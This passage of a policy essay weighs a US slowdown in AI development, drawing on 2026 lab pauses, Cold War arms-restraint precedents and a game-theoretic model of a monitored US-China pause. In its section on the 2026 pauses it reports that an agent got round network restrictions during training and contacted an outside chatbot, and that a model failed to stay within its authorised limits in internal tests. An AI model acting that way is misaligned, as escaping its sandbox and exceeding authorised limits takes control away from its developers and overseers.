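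He disputes the third promise, arguing that deregulation first gives adversaries better tools for information warfare, then puts biological weapons within more people's reach, and finally makes it more likely that someone deploys AI that nobody can control. The first two dangers follow from the way capabilities spread. If a Chinese open-weight model will match today's American one within months, criminals will soon have the capabilities that an American company develops while skipping safety work. But fast diffusion also counts against slowing down alone, because it lets a follower close most of the gap quickly once the leader stops.

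### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back some work in 2026, which is the closest thing to a real test of the United States slowing down alone. The table shows what they held back alongside the Chinese releases from the same months.

| Period | What American companies stopped or held back | Chinese releases |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. | GLM-5.3 |
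| September | OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October. | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| October and November | Anthropic announced a six-week delay to a pretraining run and a trial of a 14-day waiting period. | Hy4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.4 |

Most details of the pauses come from the two companies. OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which an agent got round network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI set no end date for the pause, but Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December, so development cannot have stopped for long.

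None of this was a national slowdown. The companies stopped particular kinds of training at different times, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra between its own two pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the changes of pace were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. The changes probably delayed progress only slightly. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, even if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress.

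Chinese developers kept releasing models while American companies paused, but those releases are weak evidence for Sacks's view. AI Under Heaven notes that Chinese equivalents usually arrive four to six months after an American advance, so a model that came out in September or October mostly reflects what American companies had released by the spring. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses what a Chinese equivalent of Mythos would mean, but Kimi K3, the model that prompted it, came out a month before the first of these pauses.

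By the same reckoning, any effect of the August and September pauses should appear between December 2026 and March 2027. By then the tighter defences against distillation and the rule on rented chips could also be slowing Chinese developers, so if Chinese models fall further behind in early 2027, nobody will be able to tell how much the pauses contributed. If they don't fall further behind, that won't show that a longer American slowdown would have no effect, because the pauses were too short to test this.

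Parrack draws a different lesson from the same events. OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of them. If so, pacing would slow a company less than it seems to, perhaps not at all. This is a reasonable guess, but supporting it would require a comparison with a company that chose to go slower and had fewer accidents. Anthropic doesn't provide that comparison, because it also had to pause.

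## Earlier cases of one country holding back

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes held back for much longer than American AI companies did in 2026, and many of the records are now public. Four chosen cases cannot establish how often restraint works, especially since they mostly involve the same two rivals. They are more useful for understanding why a country sometimes gave up little by holding back and sometimes gave up a lot.

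### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and he added toxins the following February. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* reports that the American programme had just come to fruition after 25 years of effort, and that the country destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years. Research on defences continued. Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation, and the top-secret order sent to his cabinet on 25 November, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), dropped the joint term "chemical and biological warfare".

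The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but had no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the real cause, but Western governments understood the size of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

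Nixon (1969) assured Americans that his decision would not expose them to surprise, because intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes, but he was wrong about that for about 15 years.

The Soviet Union's cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention was about as bad as one can imagine, yet it is hard to name anything the United States needed and had given up. Its nuclear weapons already deterred a Soviet attack. American anthrax bombs would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax. Vaccines, antibiotics and detectors might have, and Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons allowed research on them to continue. The losses came from poor intelligence and a treaty without inspections. A critic could fairly say that the treaty also made officials complacent, so they spent less on defences than they would have if they had known about the Soviet programme.

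Destroying the American stockpile reduced the danger from the American side, since the weapons could no longer leak or be stolen. The danger from the Soviet side rose, but probably not because the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed the American programme continued in secret. American restraint could therefore hardly have set an example for them.

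### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1996

Governments stopped testing nuclear weapons three times before they agreed on a complete ban, and the rival behaved differently each time.

| Halt | What the rival did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| November 1958 to September 1961, by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Both sides held back for nearly three years without a treaty | The Soviet Union resumed with more than 50 tests in just over two months |
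| August 1985 to February 1987, by the Soviet Union alone | The United States carried out more than 20 tests | The Soviet Union resumed |
| From autumn 1992, by the United States, after a Soviet halt that Russia continued | Russia did not resume; China tested seven more times, until July 1996 | All three signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 |

People who distrust restraint usually cite the first halt in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing and exploded a bomb two days later, so it must have prepared while diplomats were negotiating in Geneva. The tests that followed included a 50-megaton explosion, the largest ever. The Soviet Union had not broken a treaty, though, and President Dwight Eisenhower had declared in December 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing after giving notice.

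After the Soviet surprise, American scientists resumed underground tests within two weeks, but they were not ready to begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962. The head start gave the Soviet Union data and caused a political shock, but the Soviet arsenal did not overtake the much larger American one. The pause in testing had also given the world nearly three years with very little new fallout. When the two countries banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963, American officials insisted on keeping test sites and staff ready so that they could respond faster to another surprise.

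Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing is better evidence about unilateral restraint, because the United States refused to join. The Reagan administration said it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, and it pointed out that Soviet scientists had stepped up their own tests just before stopping. Gorbachev extended the halt several times but ended it after 18 months, having gained no American concession on testing. In July 1986, however, he let American scientists install seismometers near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the argument that nobody could verify a ban. The lost tests don't seem to have harmed the Soviet Union militarily.

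Gorbachev announced another halt to Soviet nuclear tests in October 1991. This time Congress responded with a law that stopped American tests for nine months and strictly limited them after that. President George H.W. Bush signed it reluctantly, and Bill Clinton extended the halt. The earlier American refusal to stop testing was therefore not final, although the end of the Cold War probably did more to change American minds than Gorbachev's earlier example.

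The third halt is also the only one of these episodes in which China was a rival that kept going. The United States lost little by stopping because it was far ahead. American scientists had carried out more than 1,000 tests, while China had carried out only 45 by 1996. The Americans could also maintain existing warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. China used the extra years to finish testing newer warheads, and then it stopped. American officials have since accused both Russia and China of very small secret tests, which are difficult to detect. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

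### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced, without waiting for a treaty, that the United States would withdraw its nuclear artillery shells and short-range nuclear missiles from around the world and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He telephoned Gorbachev shortly before the speech, and Gorbachev called back on 5 October, eight days after it, with cuts of his own. History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) recounts the exchange from the declassified transcripts. But Bush was also taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. Nuclear Pullback in 1991 Matched by Rapid Soviet Cuts* (2016), so each side had good reason to expect a favourable answer.

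The CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (November 1991) calculated that Gorbachev would destroy almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads if he kept his promises. The agency doubted that he could, and predicted that he would ask the United States for help. Congress voted money for that purpose in late November, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved. By May 1992 all the tactical warheads in the other former Soviet republics had gone back to Russia.

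The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, estimates the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals so far. The promises had no legal force and nobody could verify them. American officials have since complained that Russia did not keep all of them, and believe it still has 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads, several times the American number.

Some NATO strategists consider that imbalance a disadvantage, and Russia's nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine have made their argument stronger than it was in 1991. Still, the incomplete withdrawal removed thousands of small, portable weapons from a collapsing state. Those weapons had been one of Bush's main worries after the failed coup in Moscow that August. He also kept the weapons he relied on most. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* pointed out that his plan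 did not affect the Trident missile submarines, one of which could destroy the 50 largest Soviet cities within half an hour.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In the fourth case the United States did not hold back, because many of its leaders believed it was behind. The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev claimed his country was mass-producing such missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, compares what American intelligence expected with what the Soviet Union turned out to have.

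| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force projection | Projection by most agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

These estimates, approved in February 1960, were already more cautious than earlier ones. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 new Soviet missile tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but had counted only 15 by August. It concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort. Most agencies accepted this but still overestimated the mid-1961 force at least 35-fold. They had solid evidence that the Soviet Union was still testing the missile, and they assumed from this that it would deploy the missile widely. But the missile was too cumbersome and could not stay fuelled for long, and Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better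 one.

The evidence against a missile gap was that nobody had found signs of a large Soviet force. By April 1960 an American working group had checked about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the known test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen them. The Air Force answered that the sites must lie in regions that American spy planes had not yet photographed.

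Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the highest estimates came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force. The Army and Navy, which would have lost money to the Air Force, gave much lower ones. Eisenhower made the size of the Soviet force harder to determine by stopping U-2 spy plane flights over Soviet territory for 16 months, partly because of Soviet protests. Satellites began to photograph the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September, U.S. intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25 launchers.

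By then Washington had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Bird and Bird conclude that the United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union by 1961, and probably as early as 1959. It would still have been ahead in those years with a slower build-up, but not indefinitely. Penkovsky also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, and by about 1970 it had more than the United States.

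In this case the Soviet Union held back but gained nothing from it, because Khrushchev hid the small size of his force behind boasts and Washington responded to the boasts. A country that wants its restraint to influence a rival has to let the rival see that restraint, even if doing so makes it look weaker.

### How AI differs from these weapons

Soviet cheating did little harm to the United States in these cases because the American nuclear arsenal was already large enough to deter an attack, even if the Soviets had extra biological weapons or warheads. The main weakness of the comparison with AI is that nobody has shown that AI has a similar threshold, beyond which a rival's progress stops mattering. If a somewhat better model could find flaws that the other side's defenders miss, a country would have reason to fear falling behind at any level of capability.

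**Commercial value.** When Nixon gave up biological weapons, no company lost sales, and the armed forces had other weapons. A cap on AI research would immediately cost companies revenue and would affect models that people use for ordinary work. The comparison fits better when the restraint is narrow. Few customers would miss a model's ability to help design a pathogen, so a government could ban that ability with about the same political difficulty Nixon faced. Harmful hacking skills are harder to separate from useful ones, because defenders use the same skills to find and repair flaws.

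**Ease of copying.** A company cannot recall a model once its weights are public, so restraint in AI has to come before release. Arms control can undo a deployment decades later, as when Bush brought artillery shells home to be dismantled. Ease of copying can also help the country that slows down. An American slowdown in AI would leave Chinese developers with less to copy, an advantage that none of the four earlier cases offered. American nuclear tests in 1986, for example, taught Soviet scientists very little about building a better bomb, so stopping the tests would not have slowed the Soviet programme.

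Two of the disputes eventually ended because nuclear explosions shake the ground and missile launchers show up in photographs. The Soviet biological programme stayed hidden because a weapons plant could pass for a vaccine factory. AI is harder to hide than a biological weapons programme but easier to hide than nuclear tests or missile launchers. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to serve customers. Outsiders can easily examine a model once it is released, but it can stay secret for months before that. American analysts misjudged how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy because they relied on successful tests, which showed only what Soviet engineers could build. Anyone who uses test scores to predict how widely China will deploy AI could make the same mistake.

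The United States kept its position despite misjudging the missile gap for nearly four years and failing to uncover the full Soviet biological programme for even longer. It may have less time to correct a mistake about AI. Chinese models are released about five months behind American ones, so a secret effort of about that length could erase the whole lead before anyone noticed. Being ready to resume development would help, as it did after 1961, if a developer that stopped had kept its staff and chips. But a new training run may take about three months, which is much of the present gap.

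## Restraint that depends on the other side's conduct

A government that distrusts its rival can make its restraint depend on the rival's conduct. It might take one limited step and wait for an answer, as Bush did in 1991. It might pause and announce that it will restart if the rival pushes ahead. Or it might negotiate a limit that both sides monitor.

A limited first step carries the least risk. If American companies stopped training stronger models for two months and Chinese developers kept their speed, their lead of about five months would shrink by two at most. But Washington might not recognise a favourable reply. Gorbachev answered Bush with a list of weapons he would withdraw, whereas a Chinese developer that released nothing for two months might be holding back or between releases.

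A pause that ends if the rival advances requires the leader to notice the advance and restart its own research before the rival catches up. The better estimate for China in Gan's earlier table is nine months to catch up. If that is right and a new training run takes three months, the leader has six months to notice the advance.

### Gan's agreement game

Gan also models a negotiated pause, in which both countries stop making their models more capable and continue their safety research. In the model, a joint pause of 12 months lowers the risk of catastrophe to 27 per cent, hardly better than the 29 per cent when the leader pauses alone. A lone leader loses its lead if it pauses for longer than 12 months, but two countries can pause together for 24 months, which lowers the risk to 7 per cent. As before, this assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other one's project.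 If it doesn't, the risk is still 79 per cent.

Each country would like the other to pause while it secretly carries on. Gan gives the outcomes these values:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma and both race. Monitoring allows inspectors to look for secret AI work. If they find it in time, the other country restarts its own work and both receive a payoff of 1.0. Otherwise, the country that cheated receives 3.2.

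Inspectors don't have to be very good to make cheating a bad bet. If they have a 32 per cent chance of finding the secret work in time, a cheat can expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is what it would get by complying. Suppose inspectors find secret work at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months to respond before the cheat overtakes it. The chance of a timely discovery is then 1 − e^(−mw), and deterrence requires

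m ≥ 0.383 / w.

Both countries also have to prefer monitored cooperation to racing. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and cooperation before that loss is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept a monitoring rate above 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Months to respond | Discoveries per month needed | Cost to each country | Value of cooperating after that cost |
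|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

In the scenario, the time to respond to a secret project shrinks even though neither country's models have improved, because both countries keep installing chips. Compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts in month 18 has eight times the compute of one that starts on the first day, and it closes the same gap sooner. Cooperation holds until month 18.9, after which enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth.

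If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a country that cheated to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause at all. If the leader needed two months to restart, it could rely on the agreement only until month 10.9.

Those dates come from Gan's main case, which gives the leader an unrealistic 58-fold advantage in compute. With a 14-fold advantage, the follower catches up sooner, so cooperation lasts only eight months, or about two years if monitoring costs half as much.

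These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the price of monitoring for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control behind the payoffs. The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. It suggests that the agreement could also stop both countries from adding chips. The time to respond would then not shrink, but customers would have to manage with existing compute. Gan instead proposes that both countries do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors confirm it. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so it lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

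A cautious government might want much more monitoring than the game requires. At the minimum level, a country that cheats still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Lowering that to 10 per cent from the first day would reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, over three times what it gains by cooperating. Gan's figure also counts only resources, and leaves out the risk that inspectors in a data centre learn things their own government can use.

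The leader must also be willing to carry out its threat to restart. In the game, a race ends in catastrophe 40 per cent of the time. If governments instead put the risk at 80 per cent, as in Gan's own scenario, the leader would rather stay paused than race, and the follower would know it. The threat would become believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation would hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A government that is very frightened of AI is therefore in a weak position to threaten a race.

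### Plan A and trade pressure

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the most ambitious proposal of this kind. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is done openly.

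The plan leaves six years between the agreement and the pause, which is useful time for building an inspection system. But the pause lasts five years, far longer than cooperation holds in any of Gan's examples. To last that long, the agreement would probably need very cheap monitoring or a limit on new chips.

China may also refuse terms that keep it behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) assume that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade if it wants a mutual deal.

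Their premise is a serious problem for a joint pause, because a pause would freeze the gap with China at an unfavourable point. In the main example, Gan assumes that each country expects half of the strategic control AI will bring, even though one is behind, and this hides the problem. If the leader expects 60 per cent and the follower 40, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement lasts less than three months.

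A trade threat gives the follower more to lose by refusing. Suppose the follower loses 0.3 on Gan's scale to American restrictions whenever it refuses the agreement or inspectors catch it cheating. In the main example, cooperation would then last until about month 23 instead of month 18.9. But the threat doesn't make second place more attractive, so an offer of chips or market access might do more.

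Washington must also be willing to withdraw the threat in return for a deal. Bessent defends the present chip restrictions as a way to stay ahead, and if they will remain whatever China does, they give Beijing no reason to slow down. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry in turn threatened countermeasures after the new rule on rented chips, and that China's suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. An economist quoted in the article thinks Beijing's main aim is to stop further controls. Beijing evidently takes American pressure seriously, but there is no sign yet that such pressure can persuade it to slow down.

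### How China reads American calls to slow down

Commentators in Chinese state media mostly treat American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article published four days after Amodei's essay, quotes several of them. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua said American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved. "No company will actually slow down," he added, because each wants the others to do so while it keeps running. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

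A state newspaper chooses whom to quote, so the article shows what Beijing is content to have people say but reveals much less about what officials privately believe. The suspicion does have some basis, since Amodei asked for tighter chip controls on China in the same essay. But Ma's prediction was already partly wrong in September, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both held back some training in August.

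Some of the distrust goes back to the Cold War. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the columnist Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than ten years after the Cuban missile crisis to work towards coordinating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Someone who thinks this way would see American arms-control precedents as a warning.

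Other Chinese commentators are more hopeful. In May a commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Zhou Mi, a trade institute researcher who criticises American "zero-sum thinking" in Qi's article, also says that no country can handle AI's challenges alone.

Chinese officials have proposed talks, common governance and human control. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, and said both countries should promote the technology's development and improve its governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In November Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Beijing has asked for cooperation on safety while both sides keep developing AI, but none of these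 statements includes an offer to limit how fast Chinese models improve. This falls short of what Amodei wants in the third step of his plan.

### The talks of 2026

US and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade consultations in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government published after the summit. In both texts, the governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council wrote "in November".

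Bessent gave more detail on the eve of the next summit. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and to use the channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint reported in *Trump's Treasury Secretary* that they would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November.

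Three results came out of that meeting, none of them detailed:

- Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).
- Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them.
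- The Chinese account pledged more cooperation on AI and included Xi's remarks on safety and human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

The military agreement goes further than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement from Shenzhen includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent first said it covered "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might break the first version but not the second. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so it is unclear how binding he wants the guardrails to be.

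The two presidents discussed AI, so the November exchange took place in at least that sense. The reports from Shenzhen do not describe a separate session of the dialogue, a working incident channel or any exchange of testing methods. Trade talks moved faster. A new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

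### What each side could check

A promise not to publish the weights of dangerous models would be the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether the weights are online. It would also cover the models that criminals can use without supervision. China's proposed export licences would give Beijing the legal power to keep such a promise, and Washington could ask the same of American companies. Neither government has proposed such an exchange.

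Tests of released models are possible now, but they favour the United States. CAISI can download Chinese open-weight models and examine them for as long as it likes. Chinese officials have no such access to Claude, which Anthropic bars from use in China. Exchanging test methods would partly correct this, although each side would still have to trust the other's results.

The incident channel depends on governments admitting their own side's failures. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that reporting a failure makes everyone safer, but the burden falls on the country or company that reports it, which may also expose a weakness to attackers. They still think the channel's purpose is worth pursuing, since both countries would suffer if an AI-driven cyberattack spread through shared software. The two countries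 can cooperate in this way without trusting each other or slowing AI development.

Nobody could verify a limit on training today, because nothing the two governments announced in 2026 lets inspectors into data centres to see what the chips are doing. Amodei's embedded evaluators could confirm that an American company was keeping to a limit, but Beijing would have to trust them and has offered nothing similar for Chinese companies.

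Human control of weapons is harder still to verify, because an observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned VOA that even a person who does approve it may only be accepting a machine's recommendation under pressure. He wants the two countries to define which decisions humans must continue to make.

Intelligence agencies might already be able to meet Gan's minimum, which is one discovery every 31 months on average at the start of a pause. Outsiders cannot know whether they can, and the precedent is discouraging, since Western governments took about 15 years to learn the size of the Soviet biological programme.
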